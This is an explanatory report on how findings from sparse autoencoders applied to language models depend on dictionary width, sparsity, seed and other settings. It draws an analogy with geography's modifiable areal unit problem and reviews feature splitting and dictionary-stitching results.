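# How findings from sparse dictionary learning depend on scale and granularity

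## Sparse dictionaries and the choices that set their resolution

Sparse dictionary learning represents a signal as a sum of a few patterns drawn from a large learned set, the dictionary. Neuroscientists applied it to natural images in the 1990s. Since about 2023, researchers have applied it to the internal activity of language models, usually with a small extra network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE converts hundreds or thousands of numbers that a reader can't interpret into a short list of active units, many of which a person can name, such as units for Arabic script, DNA sequences, or legal terms. Researchers then count the units, compare them between models, and switch them on or off to see the effect.

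The units a sparse dictionary learns depend on settings chosen before training. A larger dictionary may split one unit into three narrower ones, and a different random seed may produce units with no counterpart in the first run. A finding stated in these units may therefore reflect the language model, the settings, or both.

### What an SAE takes apart

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a list of numbers, the activation vector, and it updates that list in a series of steps called layers. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, a layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result back on. The running total is the residual stream. The view of it as a shared channel, which every component reads from and writes to, goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework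 for Transformer Circuits*. If $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the vectors that enter layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention part, Attn, moves information between tokens. The multilayer perceptron, MLP, then works on each token separately, starting from $h'_\ell$, the stream with the attention output added. The vector's length is the same throughout a model, 512 in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) analyzed these two small models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, some of the earliest work of this kind.

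The numbers are often hard to interpret one at a time. Inside an MLP, each number is the output of a neuron. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Geva and colleagues (2020) counted an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model, according to the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. There is even less reason to interpret single coordinates in the residual stream, because one could rotate all the axes, adjust the weights to match, and have the same model.

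The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced this effect by training a tiny network to compress five made-up properties into two dimensions and recover them. When the properties were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three, but when each property was usually absent, it stored more than two. Storing the extra properties causes interference, because an active property makes its neighbours look faintly active too. But rare properties are seldom active together, and a nonlinear step can filter out the faint signals.

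Superposition remains a hypothesis in full-size language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive properties, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one property, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron here, even though nothing is in superposition.

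This report uses "latent" for one learned unit of an SAE and "feature" for a property that the model itself supposedly represents. A latent may or may not match a feature. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume that the model has a feature for something because the SAE has a latent for it.

### Encoding and decoding

For an activation vector $x$ the encoder computes one activation per latent, and the decoder adds up the latents' directions, each weighted by its activation:

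$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

The matrix $W_{enc}$, the vectors $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$ and the directions $d_i$ (the columns of a decoder matrix $W_{dec}$) are all adjustable in training. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero, and a latent is active on a token when $f_i(x) > 0$. The number of latents is the dictionary size, or width, and usually far exceeds the length of $x$. Training minimises

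$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)),$$

the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty $S$ for using too many latents, with $\lambda$ as the exchange rate between them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give this general form, with an optional extra term that some designs use to revive latents that have stopped firing.

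For example, let $x = (2, 4)$, and let the dictionary hold three latents with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose the encoder uses the same three directions with no bias, and $\sigma$ keeps only the largest score. The scores are 2, 4 and $2 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.8 = 4.4$, so $f = (0, 0, 4.4)$. Decoding gives $4.4 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.64, 3.52)$. This differs from $x$ by 0.64 in the first coordinate and 0.48 in the second, so the squared error is 0.64.

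The same dictionary can also describe $x$ exactly as $2d_1 + 4d_2$, but this takes two active latents. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, the single latent has a loss of $0.64 + \lambda$ and the pair has a loss of $2\lambda$, so the pair has the lower loss when $\lambda$ is below $0.64$. Suppose, for illustration, that $d_1$ is labeled "French", $d_2$ "legal" and $d_3$ "French legal text". An analyst would then read two general properties off this vector when $\lambda$ is low and one specific property when it is high. (A second exact pair, $1.33d_2 + 3.33d_3$, has the same loss as the first under this penalty.) A real encoder learns to produce a description in a single pass instead of searching through the options, but the loss pushes it in the same direction.

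### Four ways to keep the list short

L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Researchers mostly control it in one of four ways.

The original design uses ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, and penalizes the sum of the activations (their L1 norm). That sum grows with the size of each activation as well as the number of active latents, so training also shrinks activations that should be large. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied TopK to OpenAI's models. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores on each token and sets the rest to zero. The analyst can therefore set L0 directly and needs no penalty, but every token gets the same number of latents, however much information it carries.

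*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) limits the number of active latents per batch instead of per token. It keeps the $n \times k$ largest scores across a batch of $n$ tokens, and individual tokens had anywhere from one active latent to more than 80. After training, one fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so a token's latents no longer depend on the other tokens in its batch. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets scores below it to zero and leaves scores above it unchanged. The penalty counts active latents, and because a count has no usable gradient, training uses an approximate one based on scores close to the threshold.

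The toy vector shows that a threshold can silence some latents without shrinking the others. A plain ReLU with one shared bias has to subtract 4 from every score to silence the first two latents, which reduces the third from 4.4 to 0.4. A threshold of 4.2 silences the same two and leaves the third at 4.4. According to Barez and colleagues, the plain L1 design now serves mainly as a baseline.

At a fixed width, a sparser description is still typically less faithful, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues note, and even enormous dictionaries leave a good deal out. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When they ran GPT-4 on the SAE's reconstructions, its predictions were about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. They also point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$ could reconstruct every vector perfectly, by having a latent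 for each, but would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Error and sparsity scores are therefore not enough to determine how fine the units should be.

### From latents to findings

Training produces numbered latents without names. People name a latent by reading the text on which it is most active, which is sensible but can make the latent look more specific than it is. In Bricken and colleagues' dictionary, one latent appears to detect Arabic script. When its activation exceeds 5, 98% of the tokens are Arabic, but when it is barely active, only 25% are. For that reason, they graded examples from the whole range of activation.

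Nobody can label a hundred thousand latents by hand, so Cunningham and colleagues used an automatic procedure from Bills and colleagues. A language model sees passages on which the latent fires and writes a description. The model then predicts, from the description alone, how strongly the latent fires on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Among the first five latents of one dictionary, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, a label about the letter W scored 0.55, and a label about actions scored −0.11. A label can also score well when it is far too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the label "stop" scores well. They found this failure more severe in larger dictionaries, where latents are more specific, so label quality also depends on dictionary width.

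Probing starts with a property and looks for a latent that tracks it. Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, fitted a one-variable logistic regression to each latent, and recorded the best result for each task. A good result means that a single latent carries the information, but testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention.

Ablation removes a latent's contribution from the activation vector and lets the rest of the model run. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent for apostrophes, the largest drop was in the prediction of "s", the usual next token in words like "let's". Steering holds a latent at a high value. Bricken and colleagues gave their small model the numbers from 1 to 10, held the Arabic latent at its highest observed value, and sampled the continuation. Across such trials, the generated text matched the latents' labels.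 The results of both procedures depend on what else is in the dictionary. Barez and colleagues warn that when ablating a latent has little effect, the reason may be that other latents carry the same concept.

### The choices behind a finding

By the time an analyst has a label or an ablation result to report, at least six decisions have already gone into it.

| Choice | What it settles | Published examples |
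|---|---|---|
| Width | How many latents divide up the activations | Bricken and colleagues: 512 to 131,072 for one layer of 512 neurons. Gao and colleagues: 16 million for GPT-4 |
| L0 | How many latents describe one token | Bussmann and colleagues: 16, 32 and 64 |
| Seed | The random starting point of training | Barez and colleagues: few comparisons of SAE designs account for it rigorously |
| Training data | Which text supplies the activations | Bricken and colleagues: 8 billion activation vectors from the Pile. Bussmann and colleagues: a billion tokens of OpenWebText |
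| Layer | Which stage of the model's computation the SAE sees | Gao and colleagues: five sixths of the way through GPT-4, three quarters through GPT-2 small |
| Pooling | How activations on many tokens become one number for a passage | Mean, maximum or last token |

Width, L0, layer and pooling set the resolution of an analysis, or how fine its units are. A new seed or training corpus can change which units appear without changing the resolution. Researchers give reasons for some of these choices. Gao and colleagues, for example, wanted a layer late enough to hold many features but early enough not to be specialised for predicting the next token. Other choices depend on the available compute. Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and recommend trying several widths on the task at hand. Readers can therefore ask whether different choices would have changed a published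 finding.

Changing the size of a dictionary can change which features an analyst finds. Base64, for example, is a way of writing arbitrary data as text, using letters, digits and a couple of symbols. In a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found a single base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. They also trained a dictionary of 4,096 latents on the same layer of the same model, with the same penalty weight, and found three base64 latents. One fires mostly on letters within base64, another mostly on digits, and the third on strings that decode to ordinary ASCII text. This is called feature splitting. An analyst with the small dictionary would report one unit for the whole format, while an analyst with the larger one who found the letters latent first and labelled it "base64" would have a detector that skips digits.

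## The modifiable areal unit problem and its counterpart in dictionaries

Geographers have dealt with a similar problem since the 1930s. A census office collects answers from households but publishes them for zones such as tracts or counties. Statistics computed over these zones depend on the sizes and borders chosen for them, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem (MAUP). Much of what they have learned about it also applies to dictionaries, though the two problems differ in several ways.

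### From census tracts to the counties of Iowa

In 1934, C. E. Gehlke and Katherine Biehl merged census tracts into larger and larger areas and recomputed the same correlations at each step. Reynolds (1998), in *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, gives two of their results. One correlation strengthened at every step, from −0.502 to −0.763. The other weakened from −0.563 before strengthening to −0.621.

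Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor published the best-known experiment on the problem in 1979, the same year geographers coined its name. Across the 99 counties of Iowa, the correlation between the Republican share of the 1968 presidential vote and the share of residents over 65 was 0.3466. Openshaw and Taylor then used a computer to merge neighbouring counties at random into fewer zones, recomputed the correlation, and repeated this 10,000 times. The voters and counties were the same in every run, so any spread in the correlations had to come from the zone borders.

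Reynolds later ran a similar experiment on the map of Iowa, using synthetic data with the same correlation as the original data and about the same similarity between neighbouring counties. The program made 1,000 random merges at each of eight levels, four of which appear here.

| Zones | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 (no merging) | 0.35 | | |
| 45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
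| 30 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.27 | −0.26 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.22 | −0.76 | 0.90 |

This pair of variables is among the most extreme that Reynolds tried, and even for this pair, extreme correlations are rare. Going by the standard deviation, about two thirds of the ten-zone merges gave a correlation between −0.04 and 0.48. Still, a researcher with only one set of ten zones could have found a strong correlation of either sign. The correlations also varied more when there were fewer zones, as Openshaw and Taylor had found.

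Openshaw went on to search deliberately for zones that gave extreme results. *Re-engineering 1991 census geography*, by Openshaw and Rao, describes his procedure, which starts from random zones and moves small areas across the borders whenever this improves a chosen statistic. By maximising a statistic and then minimising it on the same data, he could estimate how much zoning alone could change it. In a 1984 monograph on the problem, he fixed a model's parameters in advance, searched for zones that would make the model fit, and often found them.

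### Scale and zoning effects

A scale effect is a change in a result that comes from using fewer or more zones, while a zoning effect comes from drawing the same number of zones differently. In *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, Mennis (2019) illustrates a difference in scale with census tracts and the smaller block groups nested inside them, and a difference in zoning with postal codes and legislative districts of about the same size and number.

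Real maps seldom separate the scale effect from the zoning effect. In Washington, D.C., 69% of the population was non-white, but Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, reports an average of 72% across census tracts and 56% across zip codes. An average over zones can differ from the overall figure because a small zone may count as much as a large one. Wong treats the gap between tracts and zip codes as a zoning effect, although the number of zones also differs. Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, point out that enlarging zones always moves their borders too.

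Four cells are enough to keep the effects apart. Each cell in this grid has a value of $x$ and a value of $y$:

| | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| **Top row** | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| **Bottom row** | (3, 4) | (4, 3) |

The regression slope of $y$ on $x$ is

$$b = \frac{\sum (x - \bar{x})(y - \bar{y})}{\sum (x - \bar{x})^2}.$$

Both variables have a mean of 2.5. Over the four cells, the slope's numerator is 3 and its denominator is 5, so the slope is 0.6. Merging each row into one zone and averaging its values gives (1.5, 1.5) and (3.5, 3.5), with a slope of 1. Merging each column instead gives (2, 3) and (3, 2), with a slope of −1.

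The scale effect is the change in slope from 0.6 with four units to 1 or −1 with two, depending on the merge. The difference between 1 and −1 is purely a zoning effect, since both maps have two zones of two cells each. An analyst would conclude that $y$ rises with $x$ if they saw only the rows, and that it falls if they saw only the columns.

### Why averaging usually strengthens a correlation

Merging discards the variation inside each zone. In the grid, one can split the numerator and the denominator into a part between zones, which survives merging, and a part within zones, which doesn't. (For merged zones, each squared deviation counts twice, once per cell.)

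| Merge | Numerator: between + within | Denominator: between + within | Slope between zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 4 + (−1) = 3 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Columns | −1 + 4 = 3 | 1 + 4 = 5 | −1/1 = −1 |

Within each row, $y$ falls as $x$ rises. Within each column, $y$ rises with $x$, and this pattern is larger. Merging each row into a single unit removes the fall and leaves a steeper slope, while merging each column into a single unit removes the rise and leaves the smaller, falling pattern.

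Correlations tend to strengthen because neighbours are usually alike. Suppose that two variables each have a neighbourhood part, which is the same for both variables and for everyone in the neighbourhood, and a personal part, which is independent of everything else. If each part has a variance of 1, the correlation over individuals is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Averaging over $n$ people in the same neighbourhood leaves the neighbourhood part alone but cuts the personal variance to $1/n$. The correlation over zones is then

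$$r = \frac{1}{1 + 1/n},$$

which is 0.91 for zones of ten people and 0.99 for zones of a hundred. Nobody's circumstances have changed, but most of the personal variation has averaged out.

This tendency has many exceptions. A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of two standard deviations. Reynolds explains that merging reduces both standard deviations, but the covariance over zones can rise or fall because the covariance inside a zone can have either sign. If the covariance shrinks by a larger factor than the product of the standard deviations, the correlation weakens. This happened on average in the Iowa simulation, where the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.22, and in a simulation of 400 regions that closely resembled their neighbours, where it fell from 0.80 to an average of 0.75 over 40 zones.

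### Measurements on real maps

Tuson, Yap and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating geography into a new generalized theoretical and statistical framework*, measured the zoning effect in Perth, Australia. They grouped census areas of about 430 residents into zones of about 10,000, in 100 different ways, and each time flagged the zones with unusually many emergency visits for mental health problems. On average, a census area in a flagged zone on one map was also in a flagged zone on another only 65% of the time. The figure was also 65% for crime in London, and 74% for low income in Georgia. A planner who sent help to the flagged zones on one Perth map would miss about a third of the areas flagged on another, equally reasonable map.

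Tuson and colleagues also varied the scale and estimated the strength of four relationships. The largest estimate exceeded the smallest by 20% for income and race in Georgia, 45% for crime and deprivation in London, 56% for mental health visits and socioeconomic status in Perth, and 113% for illness and age among Perth hospital patients. The estimates changed smoothly enough with scale for the team to fit a curve through them.

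Lee and colleagues found less regularity. They filled a 100-by-100 grid with random values of three variables, merged the cells into square blocks, and compared regressions before and after shifting the blocks' borders. The shift changed whether one variable's effect was statistically significant in 28 of 80 comparisons when the values were unevenly distributed, and in 8 of 80 when they were evenly distributed. These counts may overstate how far the estimates moved, because an estimate near the significance threshold can cross it after a small change.

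Lee and colleagues also correlated population density with the Democratic vote in 2020 within each US state. When they used congressional districts as the units, the correlation ranged from nearly −1 in Idaho to nearly +1 in Minnesota and Louisiana. Idaho is a poor example because it has only two districts, and any two points lie on a line. Their reanalysis of a study of the Brexit referendum is better evidence. The original study used small statistical regions and linked support for Brexit to import competition and immigration. When Lee and colleagues used the next larger regions, which related studies also use, import competition was no longer significant in some models, and higher immigrant arrivals were associated with less support for Brexit.

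### What geographers do about it

The obvious remedy is to use finer data. Tuson and colleagues argue that researchers should estimate a relationship at the smallest meaningful unit, because estimates from larger zones are biased. When data for that unit are unavailable, they extend the fitted curve down to it and use simulations to find which true effects could have produced the curve. If the smallest units can be drawn in several ways, researchers must still choose the borders, and Tuson and colleagues accept that no single true effect exists in that case.

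Openshaw argues in *Developing GIS relevant zone based spatial analysis methods* that finer zones are not always better. Many patterns exist only at a certain scale, and averaging out detail can make them easier to find. Lee and colleagues add that if a cause acts on whole towns, dividing each town into pieces makes one observation look like many, so the researcher is more likely to find an effect where none exists.

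Researchers can also report many zonings together. Lee and colleagues point out that a single alternative map is weak reassurance when dozens would have been equally plausible. Tuson and colleagues overlaid their 100 maps and coloured each small area by how often it fell in a flagged zone. *A simulated 'sandbox' for exploring the modifiable areal unit problem* (Nieves, Gaughan and colleagues, 2024) provides 1,000 ready-made sets of zones for the area around Guadalajara, Mexico, 100 at each of ten scales. *S-maup* (Duque, Laniado and Polo, 2018) offers a statistical test of how sensitive a variable is to merging areas. A result that appears at only one scale isn't necessarily wrong, though, and Mennis suggests that it may show the scale at which the underlying process operates.

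Lee and colleagues prefer zones designed for the question, provided the design comes from theory. For example, some researchers attribute drug violence in Mexico to which party controls the municipal government. For that explanation, municipalities are the right units, and results for other zones are irrelevant. But many theories don't single out a unit. Openshaw would let a computer search for suitable zones. This approach is more widely applicable but also riskier, since he had shown that one can often find zones to suit a model. He therefore suggests checking how often random zones give an equally strong result.

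The last remedy is to use statistics that do not depend on zones. King (1996), in *Why context should not count*, gives the example of Italy's population, which adds up to the same total however the electoral districts are drawn. If voters don't react to district lines, the Democratic share of all votes for the US House is also the same under any districting, but the average of the district shares is not. King accepts that someone studying the effects of district lines needs a statistic that responds to them. He also concedes that invariant statistics may be harder to find for relationships between variables, which are what most researchers want to study.

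### Tokens as people, latents as zones

Applying these ideas to sparse autoencoders is an analogy, not an established result. The terms correspond roughly as follows:

| Geography | Sparse dictionary |
|---|---|
| Person or household | Token, with its activation vector |
| Zone | Set of tokens on which a latent fires |
| Scale (number of zones) | Width |
| Zoning (placing of borders) | Random seed, or sparsity setting at a fixed width |
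| Statistic over zones | Statistic over latents |

The rule that a zone must be in one piece also has a counterpart in dictionaries. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires when a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries passes a threshold. Its zone is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, and tokens with similar vectors tend to share latents.

The splitting of Bricken and colleagues' base64 latent in a larger dictionary fits the description of a scale effect. To illustrate a zoning effect, suppose the four cells of the grid are four kinds of token, with French in the top row, English in the bottom row, legal text in the left column and casual text in the right. Let $x$ be the average sentence length and $y$ the model's average prediction error, in arbitrary units. A dictionary with a latent for each kind gives a slope of 0.6. A dictionary with two latents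 might divide the tokens by language, which gives a slope of 1, or by register, which gives a slope of −1. If the training seed determines which division the dictionary learns, it also determines the sign of the slope. Real dictionaries are much less tidy, but the same arithmetic applies whether the units are places or groups of tokens.

The sparsity setting fits the scheme less well. Changing L0 at a fixed width keeps the number of zones the same, so it resembles rezoning. But it also changes their size. If $N$ tokens have L0 active latents each on average, and the dictionary has $W$ latents, then

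$$\text{average number of tokens per latent} = \frac{N \times \mathrm{L0}}{W}.$$

In a dictionary with 4,096 latents and an L0 of 32, the average latent fires on about 7,800 of every million tokens. Raising L0 to 64 doubles this to about 15,600, and doubling the number of latents as well brings it back to 7,800. The number of zones on a map fixes their average size, but an analyst can change the number of latents in a dictionary without changing how many tokens the average latent fires on, and vice versa. A "finer" dictionary may therefore have more latents, latents that fire on fewer tokens, or both.

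### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference is that latents overlap, and this affects the formula. A person lives in one census tract, but a token with 32 active latents belongs to 32 zones at once. King's safest statistic therefore fails, because adding up the tokens in each latent's zone gives $N \times \mathrm{L0}$ instead of $N$, and the sum changes with the sparsity setting. Variation also no longer divides neatly into between-zone and within-zone parts, since that requires each individual to count once.

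A household is either in a tract or outside it, but a latent can be active on a token to different degrees, so counting every token with a positive activation as part of its zone is a choice. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent, for example, is much less specific when it is barely active. Moving the cutoff would therefore change both the size of its zone and the share of Arabic in it, without any retraining.

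Another difference is that latents come from training on the activations themselves. Census districts in Britain serve to even out the workload of the people who collect the forms, as Openshaw and Rao note, and their borders rarely follow social divisions. Latents are therefore more like zones from Openshaw's search procedure than like random merges. Two dictionaries that minimise the same loss on the same data could agree far more than two random maps of Iowa, so the range from −0.76 to 0.90 doesn't show how much they would differ. But optimisation doesn't guarantee agreement. Like SAE training, Openshaw's procedure began from a random point, and it could get stuck in a poor solution that depended on its starting zones. The usual fix was to run it several times and keep the best result. SAE training also rewards accurate reconstruction from few latents, which may not produce the best units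 for a particular analyst's question.

Finally, no census of true features exists. A geographer who doubts a result from census tracts can, at least in principle, go back to the households. An interpretability researcher has every token and activation vector, and can answer many questions about tokens without a dictionary. But tokens are not features, and widening the dictionary does not lead to a natural smallest feature. At the extreme, it leads to one latent per activation vector, which Gao and colleagues dismissed as having no structure. Openshaw thought the modifiable areal unit problem would disappear once geographers knew which objects they wanted to study. Nobody has a list of the corresponding objects for language models, or has shown that only one list is correct.

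## What changes when the dictionary grows

A larger dictionary can differ from a smaller one in three ways. A broad latent may split into several narrower ones, as the base64 latent did. A latent may appear for something the smaller dictionary had no latent for. Several latents may also combine into one, as when separate latents for "blue" and "square" in the smaller dictionary are replaced by a latent for "blue square" in the larger one.

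If latents only split as the dictionary grows, the small dictionary gives a coarse but complete picture. If new latents appear, the small dictionary has left something out. If latents combine, an analyst with the larger dictionary may find the specific combinations and miss the general properties they combine.

### Splitting

Bricken and colleagues found that a single base64 latent split into three in a dictionary of 4,096 latents and into "many more" in one of 16,384. Latents for common words split even further. One of their larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that fire mainly on "the", each in a different context.

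Some of these splits follow real differences in what the language model predicts. The base64 latent for digits gives much less weight to digits as the next token than the latent for letters does. This makes sense because the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, puts neighbouring digits into a single token, so a token with one digit is rarely followed by another digit, even in a random string. In the 512-latent dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose promotes words like "denominator" and "remainder", while a narrower latent in the 16,384-latent dictionary, for "the" in writing about machine learning, promotes "dataset" and "classifier".

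Other splits have no known meaning. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes one in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, when it completes sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". One property that matters for this task concerns position and has only two values, so two latents should be enough. The dictionary spreads it over at least ten, which fire on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no recognizable theme. The paper also gives an artificial example in which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower training loss than the best possible dictionary of two. Training can therefore favor splitting even when the pieces have no meaning.

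Splits also don't nest neatly, unlike census block groups, which an analyst can always add up to recover the tracts that contain them. Bricken and colleagues traced latents for technical writing through three dictionaries by linking latents that fire similarly on the same tokens. The links did not form a tree, because latents at one width could both split and merge to form those at the next. The researchers set the cutoff for a link at a similarity of about 0.4, partly to keep the diagram small enough to read, so the exact pattern of links depends on that choice. But if latents merge as well as split, no general rule for adding up the narrow latents will reproduce the broad ones.

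### New latents and rare concepts

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries with the same sparsity penalty on the residual stream halfway through the model. Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

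| Latents | Dead | Working latents | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

The largest dictionary is 32 times as wide as the smallest but has only about 11 times as many working latents, so comparing them by width alone overstates how much finer the largest one is. Some of the dead latents may just be rare, since one that fires once in 20 million tokens would usually count as dead.

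The San Francisco latents are an example of splitting. Templeton and colleagues also found a group of latents about earthquakes near them in the two larger dictionaries. In the smallest dictionary, none of the closest latents seemed related to earthquakes.

To find out which concepts get their own latent, the researchers chose 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods. For each concept, they gave Claude a short phrase that ended with it and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude then wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether the concept was the most important part of any description. A latent described as "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" just barely counted as a latent for Feynman, but one described as "mid-20th century physicists" did not.

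The main predictor was how often the concept's name appeared in text like the dictionary's training data. Common elements nearly always had a latent, and rare ones usually didn't. In each dictionary, the chance of having a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of working latents}}.$$

The threshold frequency for a concept to get its own latent was roughly one appearance per million tokens for the smallest dictionary and one per 12 million for the largest. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled frequency by the number of working latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. The threshold was also similar across the four categories. If this pattern continues, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens will get its own latent only in a dictionary with around a billion working latents.

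The frequencies are approximate because they come from searching for a name between two spaces, which also counts the verb "lead" as the metal. The dictionaries' training text also closely resembled Claude's, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a concept's frequency in one from the effect of its frequency in the other.

A model can represent a concept even when the dictionary has no latent for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. A dictionary can also describe a concept with several broader latents. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. If an analyst finds no latent for a rare element, the dictionary is most likely too small to include a word that rare, and a wider one could easily have the missing latent.

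### Stitching two dictionaries together

These examples show that some latents in a larger dictionary come from splitting latents in a smaller one and others are new, but not what share of the larger dictionary each kind makes up. Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to measure this, as part of a test of whether SAEs find a unique and complete set of indivisible units. They move latents from one dictionary into another and record how the reconstruction changes.

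Eight dictionaries were trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with the same sparsity penalty, doubling in width from 768 to 98,304 latents. The last column of the table gives the average number of tokens per latent, calculated with the earlier formula.

| Latents | L0 | Mean squared error | Tokens per latent, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 45,800 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 25,700 |
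| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 3,600 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 450 |

The average latent in the widest dictionary fires on about a hundredth as many tokens as the average latent in the narrowest. L0 also rises over the first few doublings of width, so the narrowest dictionaries differ from the rest in L0 as well as width.

Stitching a larger dictionary into a smaller one takes four steps:

1. For each latent in the larger dictionary, find the latent in the smaller one with the most similar decoder direction. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.
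2. If the highest similarity is below 0.7, an angle of more than about 46 degrees, label the latent novel. Otherwise, label it a reconstruction latent.
3. Add the novel latents to the smaller dictionary one by one.
4. Link the remaining latents to every latent in the smaller dictionary that passes the 0.7 threshold. Then swap each linked group as a whole, taking out the old latents and putting in the new ones.

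Some latents from a larger dictionary improve the reconstruction only if they replace a latent from the smaller one. For example, suppose the activation vector is (3, 1) and the smaller dictionary has one latent, with direction (1, 0), which reconstructs the vector as (3, 0) with a squared error of 1. Adding a latent with direction (0, 1) and an activation of 1 removes the error. Suppose instead that the larger dictionary has a latent with direction (0.96, 0.28) and an activation of 3.16. Adding it gives (6.03, 0.88), with an error above 9, because the two latents point in nearly the same direction and the sum includes their shared component twice. Replacing the old latent with the new one gives (3.03, 0.88), with an error of about 0.01.

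Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 (43%) have no close match among the 768 in the smaller one. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. Where this latent fires, the smaller dictionary's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger dictionary's rises about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. Leask and colleagues found a similar pattern when they averaged over all 657 latents, so the smaller dictionary does particularly badly on the text that these latents cover.

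Some latents would go unmatched even if the width stayed the same, because training is partly random. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 94% of latents had a close match, so retraining alone would leave about 6% unmatched, far less than 43%.

Adding the novel latents, those below the threshold, reduced the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%. The larger dictionary's error is 18% lower than the smaller one's, so the novel latents account for roughly half the improvement, and most of the rest must come from the swaps. Leask and colleagues report in one place that the swaps reduce the error on average and in another that a swap generally increases it. Both can be true if many swaps raise the error slightly and a few lower it a lot. Either way, the swaps together must reduce the error, since they lead to the larger dictionary. They also almost always lower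 L0, so the larger dictionary describes material the smaller one already covered more accurately and with fewer active latents.

The linked groups also contain evidence that latents combine. Sometimes one latent in the smaller dictionary links to two narrower ones in the larger one, which is ordinary splitting. But some latents in the larger dictionary link to several in the smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would link to both "blue" and "square". The sparsity penalty can favour such a latent even if it adds no information, as it favoured the "French legal text" latent in the earlier example.

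### What counts as a match

The figure of 43% depends on the 0.7 threshold. Leask and colleagues chose it by adding latents to the smaller dictionary one at a time and plotting the change in error against similarity. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and those above it tended to increase it. This is a sensible way to choose a threshold, but it gave a value of about 0.4 for another model. That experiment used two dictionaries, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

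The method could gradually turn the smaller dictionary into the larger one in both models. But a latent whose closest match has a similarity of 0.5 counts as novel in GPT-2 and familiar in Gemma, so the share of novel latents is a poor basis for comparing the two models.

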